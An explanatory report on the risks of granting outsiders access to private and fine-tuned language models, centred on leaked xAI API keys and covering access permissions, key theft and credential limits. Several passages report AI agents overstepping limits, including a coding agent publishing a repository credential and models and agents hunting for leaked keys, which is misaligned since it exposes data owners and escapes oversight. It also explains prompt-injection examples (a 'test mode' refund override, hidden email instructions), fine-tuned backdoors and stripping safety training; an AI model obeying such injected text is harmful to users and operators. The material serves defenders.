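# Security risks of giving outsiders access to private and fine-tuned language models

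## The xAI key leak and the terms needed to understand it

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, keep many private models, which they do not offer to the public. Some private models are unpublished variants, meaning unreleased, experimental or specially configured versions of a model. Others have had extra training on the company's own documents. An outside party is anyone who can use a private model without working for its owner. Customers, contractors and safety testers are usually invited, but someone who finds a leaked password can also get in.

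One such accident became public on 1 May 2025. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), security journalist Brian Krebs's news site, reported that an xAI employee had left a working key to the company's models on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The key gave access to at least 60 private and fine-tuned models. xAI, the maker of Grok, was then Elon Musk's separate AI company. It has since become part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, and Musk said in October 2026 that it would become SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026).

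### How the keys got out

Software uses a model through a back-end interface, or API (application programming interface), while people use a chat page. A law firm that wants ten thousand letters summarised, for example, can write a program that sends each one to the API and collects the answers. Software can also configure or train a model through the API if the model's owner allows it. Each request carries an API key, a secret string that lets whoever holds it act as the account's owner. On its *Security* page, xAI advises customers to treat these keys like passwords or credit card details.

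The xAI employee's key was in an .env file, where programs commonly keep their settings and passwords, and the file was uploaded with the rest of the project to a public repository (a project folder on GitHub). GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for exposed secrets and sells tools for finding them, detected the key on 2 March 2025 and automatically emailed the employee a warning. Hundreds of similar emails went to other developers at the time, and nobody at GitGuardian looked further, although the employee's address ended in x.ai. Two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys found the key independently and posted about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian then checked the key and found that it still worked on 30 April, 59 days after the warning.

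GitGuardian spent a few hours looking for a security contact at xAI before sending an email. Twelve hours later, xAI replied, asking GitGuardian to submit the report through xAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws. A few hours after that, the repository was removed and xAI revoked the key, without any word to GitGuardian. The KrebsOnSecurity story mentions only the removal of the repository; the revocation is known from GitGuardian's own account. Revoking the key was the more important step, because anyone who had copied it could otherwise have kept using it after the repository was gone.

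The second leak occurred on 13 July 2025, when Marko Elez, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting team associated with Musk, uploaded a script, agent.py, that contained an xAI key. KrebsOnSecurity reported on 14 July that the key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest of which, grok-4-0709, was five days old. The repository disappeared soon after Caturegli emailed Elez, but Caturegli found that the key still worked.

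The July report also calls the person behind the first leak a DOGE worker, and CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* repeats this. The May report describes the person as a member of xAI's technical staff, which is probably right, since it fits the x.ai email address that GitGuardian saw.

Leaks like these are common enough that GitHub looks for them. Three weeks after the second leak, GitHub's *Secret Protection expands default pattern support and adds additional validators* (2025) announced that push protection now covered xAI keys. This feature blocks an upload when it recognises a key in it.

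### Which models the first key reached

Developers make a base model by training it on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on several thousand of its discharge letters. The new model would write in the hospital's style, but it might also have memorised details about some of the patients. Access to a fine-tuned model can therefore be more sensitive than access to the model it came from.

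The account behind the first key could use public models such as grok-2-1212, an apparently unreleased model (grok-2.5V), a development model (research-grok-2p5v-1018), and private models with names like tweet-rejector and grok-spacex-2024-11-04. GitGuardian sorted the models into these categories partly by name. Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that xAI appeared to have fine-tuned some of the models on SpaceX data and others on Tesla data.

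GitGuardian stopped its investigation at that point to warn xAI, and later wrote that it could only speculate about the models' training data. It thought the models probably contained some intellectual property of X, Tesla or SpaceX, and that careful questioning could have extracted it. Caturegli saw no indication that the key gave access to government or user data, but he also thought the private models had likely been trained on proprietary material and might reveal details of internal projects. Neither account includes any answers from these models, so it is unknown whether they would have revealed anything secret.

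The two reports establish that the key was valid and that the account behind it could query the models. Nobody showed that the account could train the models, change the instructions xAI gives them for other people's conversations, or reach those people.

xAI's current documentation helps a little here. In xAI's *API Reference*, as it stood in September 2026, an ordinary key covers queries, stored files and batches of requests, among other functions, and there is no fine-tuning in the list. Creating or changing keys takes a separate management key, as xAI's *Using Management API* explains. The list also marks an upper limit, because a new key has no permissions at all until someone grants it particular models and functions, according to xAI's *Management API*. All this describes the service more than a year after the leaks. It makes a key that could retrain Grok seem unlikely, without ruling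 one out for the spring of 2025.

### Three claims about what an attacker could do

Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, told KrebsOnSecurity that an attacker with direct access to the model and its back-end interface could use it for prompt injection, "tweak" the model to serve the attacker's own purposes, or try to "implant code into the supply chain". GitGuardian sells protection against leaked keys, so it has an interest in people taking the danger seriously. More importantly, Winqwist did not explain how an attacker could use the key to do any of these things. Her claims may still be true of other models and other kinds of access, so anyone deciding what access to grant has to test each claim separately.

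**Prompt injection** is text from an untrusted source that makes a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The operator is the business that runs the model for its users, and it usually places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. An airline's system prompt might tell the model to discuss only bookings and never to promise a refund. In a direct injection, a customer types that the assistant is now in test mode and the refund rule no longer applies, and the assistant promises a refund. Injection can also come through third-party content. For example, an employee might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email when one message contains white text on a white background ordering the assistant to forward the latest invoices to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the employee has done nothing wrong and may never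 find out why it happened.

A stolen key does not obviously help with either. The holder normally writes the whole request, including the system prompt, so there is no operator to override, and only the holder receives the answer. To harm someone else, the attacker would have to test wordings on the private model until one works, then plant it where another person's assistant will read it. That is plausible, but attackers often succeed without private access. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts their success rate at about 50% when they get ten attempts. The rate has been falling, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Assessing the risk of a stolen key therefore requires measuring how much private access adds to an attack that often works anyway.

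**Altering the model**, taken literally, means fine-tuning it for the attacker's ends. Some companies sell fine-tuning through the back-end interface. OpenAI, for example, documents a type of request that starts a fine-tuning job. An attacker could do this with a stolen key only if the key permitted such requests. If "tweak" means only giving the model new instructions, any key holder can do it, but the instructions affect only that holder's own conversations.

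How much an attacker gains by retraining a model depends on where its safeguards are. In safety training, developers train the model itself to refuse certain requests, such as requests for ransomware. More training might undo this. A safeguard classifier is a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests or answers while the model is in use, and retraining the model does not change the filter.

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, but lifted some of the safeguards in Mythos for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It did the same with the 5.2 versions in November 2026. If a user asks Fable 5.2 for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), classifiers block the request and another model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger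 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Organisations that want Mythos can apply through a verification programme.

Filters also stop people who mean no harm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. A classifier that blocks 3 of every 100 innocent requests has a false positive rate of 3%. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but this figure includes justified interventions, so it is not a false positive rate. Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust.

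A safeguards-off model is one that runs without its classifiers, usually for testing. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 without them to see how many of 1,829 published software flaws it could find again, and it found 81.3%. Such a model may still have its safety training and refuse some requests. Neither KrebsOnSecurity nor GitGuardian reported which of these protections covered the 60 xAI models. Neither an outsider who reaches an unpublished variant nor the variant's owner can assume that it has the same protections as the public version.

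Retraining could also give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, the model might write sound code unless a request mentions a particular bank, in which case it would put a security flaw in the login page. According to Help Net Security's article on attackers, a few hundred malicious documents in the training data can be enough to create a backdoor. But an attacker can't add those documents with a key that only allows questions.

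**Code in the supply chain.** The software supply chain consists of the packages, tools and build systems that people use to make software. The developer of a photo app, for instance, seldom writes the code that resizes pictures. The app's build system downloads a package for it from a package registry, a public store of code, such as PyPI for Python, that programs download from automatically. If an attacker gets malicious code into the resizing package, it ends up in the photo app and every other program that downloads that version, and their developers may not notice for some time. Language models are part of this chain because many developers now use coding agents, which are models that read, write and run code with tools.

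This claim requires the most steps of Winqwist's three. One of the exposed models would have to be writing code that xAI or someone else was going to use, and the attacker would have to change what it wrote for them. Querying the model from a separate program does not change its output for other users. In a weaker version of the claim, the attacker has the private model write malicious code and then gets it into a package another way, such as by using a stolen registry password. In that case, the leaked key gives the attacker a capable assistant, and the important question is whether a public model would have worked just as well.

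### Whether anyone misused the keys

There are no reports that anyone misused the leaked keys. The cloud security company Wiz keeps a database of incidents, and its entry for the first leak, *xAI leaked API key* (2025), classifies it as "research" and lists no attacker. However, the entry cites only the KrebsOnSecurity story, so it is hardly independent confirmation. CPO Magazine asked two outside security specialists about the July leak. Both were critical that it could happen, and neither mentioned any misuse.

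This is weak evidence. xAI was best placed to see who had used the first key, but it did not respond to KrebsOnSecurity's request for comment, and it may not have been able to answer fully. It now keeps API requests and responses for 30 days in case it needs to check them for abuse, then deletes them automatically. If the same rule applied in the spring of 2025, then by 30 April, when GitGuardian wrote to the company, xAI had already deleted its record of what anyone had asked those models during roughly the first half of the 59 days.

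## Deciding what to grant: what each kind of access allows

As far as anyone has shown, the leaked xAI key only let its holder query models. Invited outsiders often get more access than that, sometimes by accident. OpenAI's platform for business customers has separate permissions for querying models, reading files, starting fine-tuning jobs and editing shared prompts, but the built-in role for an ordinary project member includes all four. If a company makes a contractor a member so that she can try out a model, she can also fine-tune models in that project and rewrite its prompts.

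OpenAI advises giving contractors narrow roles, such as read-only access, but read-only access still carries risk. With the ready-made viewer role, a contractor can't query a model but can read the project's files and prompts. A company that worries mainly about its documents may be safer giving a contractor permission only to query a model.

### The permissions in order of power

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token it might use. Some back-end interfaces return these probabilities along with the answer. Fine-tuning services often report a related number while a job runs, called training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. An attacker can use either number to measure how close a failed attempt came to working. If the attacker's wording fails but makes the desired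 answer twice as likely as the last attempt did, the attacker knows to continue in that direction. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that probabilities can also reveal a model's size and some of its internal design.

The most powerful permission is to download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the owner's involvement.

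| Access | What an attacker gains | Who is harmed | What the owner can still see or revoke | Does it change what others use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query a model | Answers, perhaps with memorised data; a place to rehearse attacks | The owner, people in the training data, targets of the rehearsed attack | Sees requests if it logs them; can cut off access | No |
| See token probabilities or training loss | A score for each failed attempt; clues to the model's design and training data | The same people, with less effort | Sees requests; can stop returning the numbers | No |
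| Read stored files and logs | Documents, training examples, other people's conversations | Everyone whose information is in them | Sees downloads if it logs them; can't get copies back | No |
| Submit fine-tuning jobs | A version with weaker refusals or a backdoor | Targets of that version; its users, if someone deploys it | Can inspect the training examples and delete the version | Only once someone deploys the new version |
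| Edit a shared system prompt or choose which model serves users | Control over the answers other people get | Every user of the service | Can reverse the change, but not what users did in the meantime | Yes, at once |
| Use a safeguards-off model | Answers that filters would block, such as working exploits | Victims who may have no connection with the owner | Sees requests, unless it has agreed not to; can cut off access | No |
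| Download the weights | A permanent copy to study, retrain and pass on | Potentially all of the above | Nothing, once the copy is made | No, unless the attacker gets others to use the copy |

This order reflects how much an attacker could do and how little the owner could do about it afterwards. It is rough, and some placements are debatable. Fine-tuning ranks above reading files mainly because it can undo safety training cheaply. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service, compromised its safety training, though that model is now several generations old. A company with valuable files and a harmless model might reasonably rank reading files above fine-tuning.

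The choice of model matters as much as what an outsider is allowed to do with it. Charnock and colleagues sort access by how far an evaluator can see into a model. Their black-box category, in which the evaluator only sends questions and reads answers, includes models with their safeguards turned off and helpful-only models, which never had safety training. This makes sense for judging how thorough an evaluation can be, but it can mislead when judging danger, because someone planning a cyberattack may have no use for a model's internal calculations but a lot of use for a model that answers every question.

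### Effects on one's own session and effects on other people

Query access does not let an attacker change a model's weights, so hostile questions affect only the attacker's own session. If the owner later trains on those conversations, however, the attacker could alter the model by planting examples in them.

Someone who can edit a shared system prompt can change how the assistant treats every user at once. In the airline example, they can delete the refund rule for all customers without having to trick the assistant, whereas a customer who tricks it gets one improper refund.

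A fine-tuning job normally produces a new version of the model and leaves the old one in service, so a hostile version harms the airline's customers only if somebody switches the assistant over to it. An owner can therefore let outsiders submit jobs while its own staff decide what to deploy, as long as no outsider has both permissions. It is easy to grant both by mistake. On OpenAI's platform, a person with several roles has the permissions of all of them, so two roles that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together.

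Letting outsiders add or change files is also risky, because a colleague may later use a file for training, or an assistant may consult it when answering other people. If an assistant does consult it, the outsider can carry out a prompt injection just by uploading a document.

Wang and Luan's survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), similarly separates attacks that use data to affect a model, such as harmful fine-tuning, from attacks that extract a model's training data or copy the model. But it groups jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, with harmful fine-tuning. A jailbreak doesn't change the model for other users, so for decisions about access it belongs with ordinary queries.

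Access limited to one's own session can still be dangerous. An attacker can use a model with its safeguards off to write an exploit and then attack a hospital with it. To assess the damage, the owner needs to know what the model revealed or helped with. If a shared prompt was affected, the owner also has to find and repair whatever other people received.

### What a private model adds

Most attackers can already query a capable public model, so the risk of granting access to a private one comes from what the private model offers beyond that. It may lack the public version's filters. It may also have internal data in its weights, which an attacker can extract by asking questions instead of stealing documents.

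Private models are often closely related to a model that the public uses. An attacker who wants to trick a bank's assistant could test attacks on an earlier version of the same model, where the bank's fraud team isn't watching. Wang and Luan note that attackers can use a copied model to craft inputs that fool the original. A related model might serve the same purpose without the work of copying, but how well this works depends on how similar the two models still are.

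Finally, private models give hints about how a company works, some of which are visible before anyone queries a model. On OpenAI's platform, every ready-made role lets its holder list the models available to the organisation. A model named "merger-review-draft" would suggest that the company is reviewing a merger.

### Grading four of the xAI models

The grades below, for the four non-public models that KrebsOnSecurity named, rest largely on inference, since nobody has published any of the models' answers.

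The SpaceX model, grok-spacex-2024-11-04, has the highest grade. From the name alone, it looks like a version of Grok made for SpaceX in November 2024. Queries could have revealed engineering or business information if it was one of the models that GitGuardian suspected xAI of fine-tuning on SpaceX data, but they might have revealed very little if it was ordinary Grok with a SpaceX system prompt.

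Tweet-rejector is harder to grade. The name suggests a model that rejects posts on X, but it could equally have screened training data or Grok's own drafts. If it screened live posts, an attacker could have tried different wordings until one passed and then posted it. The grade would then be high, because X's users would have seen material the filter was meant to block. The grade would be low for the other two uses.

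The research version, research-grok-2p5v-1018, gets a middle grade. Its name suggests an experimental form of Grok 2.5V, perhaps from 18 October. Experimental models sometimes lack the filters of a finished product, so it might have answered questions that public Grok refused, though the name doesn't show whether it did.

The apparently unreleased grok-2.5V gets the lowest grade. The V may stand for vision, the ability to interpret images. xAI had already launched Grok 3 in February 2025, before GitGuardian's first warning, so it probably no longer planned to release version 2.5. Access to a model that was still due for release would matter more, because it would interest competitors and attackers could practise on the model beforehand.

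An owner that grades its models can grant access to each one separately. xAI's keys now allow this, but xAI's *Accounts and Authorization* also describes a wildcard setting that gives a key access to every model available to the team. With that setting, a tester invited to try grok-2.5V could also have queried the SpaceX model.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) gave that name to the practice of letting people use a model without giving them the model file. The owner keeps the file because anyone who has it can copy it. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

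The owner needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. In the early days of GPT-3, for example, OpenAI allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, prohibited spam, and considered social media posts case by case. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape those rules. These controls can still allow some changes. For example, a customer can propose a fine-tuning job, which the owner checks and runs on its own machines.

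Shevlane argues that releasing only part of a model is a poor substitute for controlling access to it. Microsoft researchers tried a partial release with DialoGPT, a chatbot that sometimes produced offensive text. They published the model but left out the code it needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a replacement online could use it for anything. The researchers had no way to limit the model to good uses or take it back.

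In the xAI leak, the control over who could use the models failed completely, but the models apparently stayed on xAI's servers, so xAI could end the access by revoking the key. Revoking a key would not have ended access to leaked weights.

### Official guidance

For an ordinary company, the most useful official document is probably *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, a European standards body. It requires developers who offer an API to outside customers or collaborators to guard against attacks through it, for example by limiting how fast anyone can query the model. They must also tune models in a separate environment and keep non-public training data out of the systems that serve users. But a fine-tuned model may have memorised some of that data, which is then present wherever the model runs, so ETSI also recommends checking whether users can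 reconstruct training data from the model's answers.

ETSI is less strict about shared prompts than it should be, given how powerful they are. It requires an audit trail that covers prompts, but only recommends a log of changes to system prompts. Without that log, the airline might find its refund rule missing and not know who deleted it or when.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, sets much stricter requirements for protecting weights. It covers only the most advanced models, and the people who led the drafting assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Signatories promise to keep a register of every device that stores model weights and to encrypt unreleased weights. They also promise to authorise each person and program that can reach unreleased weights through an interface, to recheck those authorisations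 at least every six months, and to run background checks on contractors who might access the weights. A hospital with one fine-tuned model is outside the code, but it could copy the six-monthly check with little effort.

American guidance is less complete. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated in October 2026, lists planned overlays for language models and for AI developers, but has an outline only for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies. The title uses "Super Intelligence" because an executive order told agencies to write that instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has also issued a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile. The legal blog Inside Privacy quotes the draft's advice to keep an inventory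 of models, APIs, keys and agents, with their permissions. With this inventory, a company can quickly find out what an exposed key gives access to.

### What restriction costs

Customers can lose a great deal when access closes. A Reuters story in TechCentral, *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone. The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that at least 100 executives, security experts and academics objected to the government's moves. Later that month OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, but warned that making such limits permanent would keep useful tools from developers, businesses and cybersecurity professionals.

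Limited access also hinders safety research. Most outside evaluators can only query a model, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and Charnock and colleagues argue that such limits cause them to miss dangerous capabilities. The White House blocked British officials from testing advanced American models but had reversed that decision by October, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The administration had still not published its framework for access to advanced models, which left it unclear which models were covered, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

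Shevlane foresaw the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that own the models. He replied that publishing the weights lets everyone use a model but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He added that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. The second point is less reassuring after June 2026, because government rules can also shut out legitimate users overnight.

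Gomes objects on more practical grounds that people who are refused access go where nobody can supervise them. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This shows that bans are hard to enforce, but not that lifting them would be safer. Gomes is also mainly concerned with models that anyone can download. Still, a contractor who can't use a company's private model may well paste the company's documents into a public chatbot, where the company has no logs.

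The benefit of restricting access may also be short-lived. CyberScoop reported that the Five Eyes intelligence alliance expected hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5 to be widely available within the year, despite companies' efforts to withhold them. If that is right, an owner who restricts a model only because of its abilities should plan to revisit the decision within months. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model trained on confidential documents, because progress at other companies won't make those documents public.

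## Issuing credentials and limiting what a stolen one opens

Outsiders often hold access that nobody meant them to have. A careless upload caused the xAI leaks. A harmless key can also gain new powers years after someone created it, a contractor's login can reach models unrelated to the contractor's job, and a supplier can lose its customers' keys. These cases all involve credentials, meaning anything a service accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, an API key or a logged-in session. Owners can't prevent every loss, so they should also give each credential as little access as possible.

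### Old keys that gain new powers

For over a decade, Google told developers that API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret. A website that shows a Google map has a key in its code, where any visitor can read it. The key identifies the customer to bill, and a stranger could do little else with it. But the same kind of key also works as a password for Google's Gemini language models.

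Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (February 2026) explained how a key issued for one use can gain the other. Suppose a bakery put a key on its website in 2023 to show customers a map. Two years later, one of its developers turned on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project to try out a chatbot. From then on, the map key also gave access to Gemini, and Google didn't tell the bakery. Anyone who copied the key from the web page could read the files the developer had uploaded for the chatbot, run up charges, or use up the bakery's quota so that the chatbot stopped working.

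Leon's employer, Truffle Security, makes a scanner for leaked keys. It searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a huge archive of public web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

The number of keys is better established than the harm. Truffle Security tested that Google key by requesting a list of available models, which shows that the key worked. Leon doesn't report how many of the 2,863 projects contained private files, or whether anyone had stolen such files.

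Google first said, in November 2025, that the keys were working as intended. It reclassified the problem as a bug a week later, after Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites. Google then began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini, and it plans to make new keys from AI Studio, its tool for developers, work only with Gemini. Leon had not yet seen a fix for the underlying cause when the article came out.

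The bakery could have avoided this by restricting its key to Maps. Google offered that setting, but a new key was unrestricted by default, so it worked with every service in the project, including services the bakery added later. Similarly, a contractor's key that covers "all models" will also cover any confidential model the owner adds later. If the key instead lists the permitted models, it won't cover a new one until somebody adds that model to the list.

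### A contractor's login and a guessed address

In April 2026, a small group on a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, they did so on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for using the model defensively.

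According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026), one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic and already had access to some of its systems. The group used leaked information about how Anthropic had set up earlier models to guess where the model was on the network. Hackers had taken that information from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI.

Tom's Hardware reports that the hackers got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source gateway (a program that passes requests from a company's software to various AI services). The newsletter Savvymonk attributes the malicious code in LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP. The compromise of a free tool thus appears to have exposed a recruitment company, whose files helped strangers find a restricted model at a third company.

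Anthropic has confirmed much less than this. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through the systems a vendor uses for its work with Anthropic. The Next Web adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The contractor's role and the guessed address come from Bloomberg's reporting, and the LiteLLM step is even less directly sourced to the group.

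If the account of the incident is right, the guess should not have worked. Kyars (2026), writing on a personal blog, notes that a properly designed system returns an error when someone guesses an address. Names that were harder to guess would have helped only until the next leak, so the server should check on every request whether the user has permission to use that model, however they found the address.

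The owner should preferably make that check itself. A vendor may give all its contractors the same permissions because that is easier to manage, and the owner may not find out. If the owner's server holds the list of who may use which model, a careless vendor can't expand anyone's access. The drawback is that a contractor who moves to a new task has to wait for the owner to update the list.

According to Fortune, the group was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story, though not for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the members shared the contractor's login. If they did, Anthropic or the vendor might have noticed one account being used from several places at once, but only if each contractor had a separate account.

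### Tools that store keys and prompts

Companies also give credentials to software. Opik, Comet's tool for testing applications built on language models, stores keys so that it can query the models. Gateways such as LiteLLM do the same. If a company has accounts with ten AI services, its gateway probably holds ten keys, and whoever breaks into it gets all of them.

Microsoft (2026) described three such break-ins at systems that companies used to run AI. Together, the break-ins exposed keys to AI services, database logins and virtual keys, which a gateway issues to its users in place of the real ones. Virtual keys are useful for giving outsiders access because a contractor never sees the company's real key, and the gateway can limit what the virtual key does. But virtual keys also make the gateway a better target. Microsoft advises companies to find out which of their AI management pages are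 open to the internet, restrict who can administer them, and watch for a gateway that starts running programs or reading stored secrets.

Copies of data made for testing also need their own credentials. Together AI, which runs open models for paying customers, collected samples of its customers' prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July 2026. It kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Faisal (2026) recounts in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's coding agents then put the credential for that repository into a public project on GitHub. An intruder found the credential and downloaded the prompts.

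The agent could read the credential and publish code, which was enough to expose the credential without an employee mishandling the file, as one did at xAI. Together AI could have kept the credential where the agent couldn't read it, or issued one that expired when the tests ended. It could also have tested with invented prompts, although these tend to miss the odd things that real customers type.

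### Resellers that can read prompts

Many developers reach models through a router such as OpenRouter, which takes requests through a single API and passes each one to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers. Some providers pass the request on to another company. Every company that handles the request can read the whole prompt, and prompts often contain credentials. A coding agent that reads a project folder to fix a bug may send passwords stored in the folder along with the code.

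HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led an experiment to find out where prompts go. The team put bait in about two million prompts to AI services (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each prompt contained a web address that appeared nowhere else and a set of fake keys to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys belonged to an empty account, and nobody had an honest reason to use them. If someone did, the team could tell which prompt that person had read.

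Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that at least three providers were leaking customers' data, and none of them knew until researchers told them. The researchers had put fake keys in the requests they sent to providers. Attackers got a couple of hundred of these keys, tested some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. In the worst case, attackers took every request the researchers had sent to one provider during a few short periods. The fake keys had travelled alongside real customers' prompts, so the attackers almost certainly have some of those prompts too.

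*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a marketplace that sent each request to whichever reseller charged least. A reseller could read and keep prompts without breaking in, simply by turning on ordinary logging. The resellers the researchers traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, who were trying stolen logins one at a time on the researchers' test servers.

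Some of the leaked prompts carried a request for zero data retention, a setting under which a provider shouldn't routinely store a prompt after answering it. The team found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had visited the web addresses in about two-thirds of the prompts marked this way or marked "no data collection". A visit to an address is weaker evidence than the use of a key, because an automatic security check can cause it. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, gave that explanation for visits by its own systems and said it had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached anyone else. A security check is less likely to explain another of the team's findings, that a bait address turned up in a company's internal chat in China.

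OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. (An endpoint here is one provider's entry point for one model.) It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter linked to notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI but didn't say whether these are the three providers it dropped.

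OpenRouter's customers can restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints and exclude providers that may store data. A provider that never trains on prompts may still keep them, so opting out of training isn't enough. As Moore puts it, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", so even the stricter settings depend on companies that the customer has never dealt with.

Removing credentials from prompts before they leave the company is more reliable, and some filters do this automatically for common types of key. Using the model provider directly also helps, since fewer companies see the prompt. Running an open model in-house avoids the problem, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that, for most teams, this makes sense only for their most sensitive work. An owner who lends a private model to a contractor should ask which tools the contractor will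 use with it, because a key to the model can end up in a prompt to another service.

### Automated searches for keys

Thieves can find an exposed key within minutes. Entro Security's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes how the company leaked cloud keys on purpose and waited for someone to try them. The first attempt came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

Attackers can use a key even faster when they steal it themselves. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an attack on a set of decoy servers. Six rented machines, posing as a web crawler called GrokBot, took 53 fake AWS keys over six days. They tried each key on Bedrock, Amazon's service for using language models, within ten seconds of stealing it, and always picked the cheapest model.

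Outsiders also search for models that answer without a proper key. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded about 80,000 sessions from two network addresses, aimed at models from most of the large developers. The scanner sent harmless prompts, including "hi" more than 32,000 times, and often asked how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise thinks the prompts were meant to identify the model without setting off an alarm. An owner who watches only for dangerous prompts would miss a scan like this.

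Pillar Security describes a commercial operation that finds exposed AI systems, checks that they work and resells access to them. A stolen key can therefore pass between several people, and the one who eventually uses it may know nothing about the company it came from.

AI systems now search for keys as well. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its own models had looked for leaked keys, and Amazon has found agents scanning AI gateways. An agent might do this only because a key would help it finish its task, without any criminal purpose.

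Wiz looked at 50 leading AI companies and found that 65% had leaked working secrets on GitHub, according to TechRadar's *Leading AI companies keep leaking their own information on GitHub*. Many of the secrets were in places that ordinary scanners skip, such as deleted copies of projects. Almost half of Wiz's warnings either didn't reach the company or got no useful response.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection, and the decoys were in places where attackers were likely to look. Nobody has reported misuse of the leaked xAI keys, but an owner can't assume that a leaked key will go unused. If an attacker can try a key within ten seconds, revoking it within the hour is too late to prevent the first use. The damage then depends on the limits the owner set when issuing the key.

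### Six limits and what they cost

An owner has six main choices when it issues a credential, though not every AI service offers all of them. The owner can add the missing ones by putting its own gateway in front of the model, but then it has to protect the gateway too.

| Choice | What it limits | What it doesn't stop | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential per person | Confusion about who did what; the owner can cut off one person alone | A thief who has that person's key | More accounts to open and close; colleagues can't share a script with a key in it |
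| A list of permitted models | The number of models a stolen key opens | Misuse of the models on the list | Someone has to update the list for each new task |
| Expiry | Use of old, forgotten keys | Use in the first minutes after a theft | Programs stop working when the key runs out |
| Network limits | Use from anywhere except approved networks | An attacker who is already inside one | Trouble for people who travel, work from home or rent cloud machines |
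| A spending cap | Charges and the number of requests | A few cheap but damaging requests | Honest work stops when it reaches the cap |
| Separate keys for querying and training | Retraining of a model with a stolen query key | Theft of data through questions | Two secrets to look after; automated jobs that train and then test need both |

The list of permitted models and the separate training key give the most protection for the effort involved, and neither gets in the way of a contractor who only needs to query one model. People tend to copy a query key into many scripts and notebooks, each of which can leak, whereas a training key can stay on the one machine that submits training jobs. Leon similarly argues for separating public keys from secret ones, because developers can't tell which keys to hide when both have the same format.

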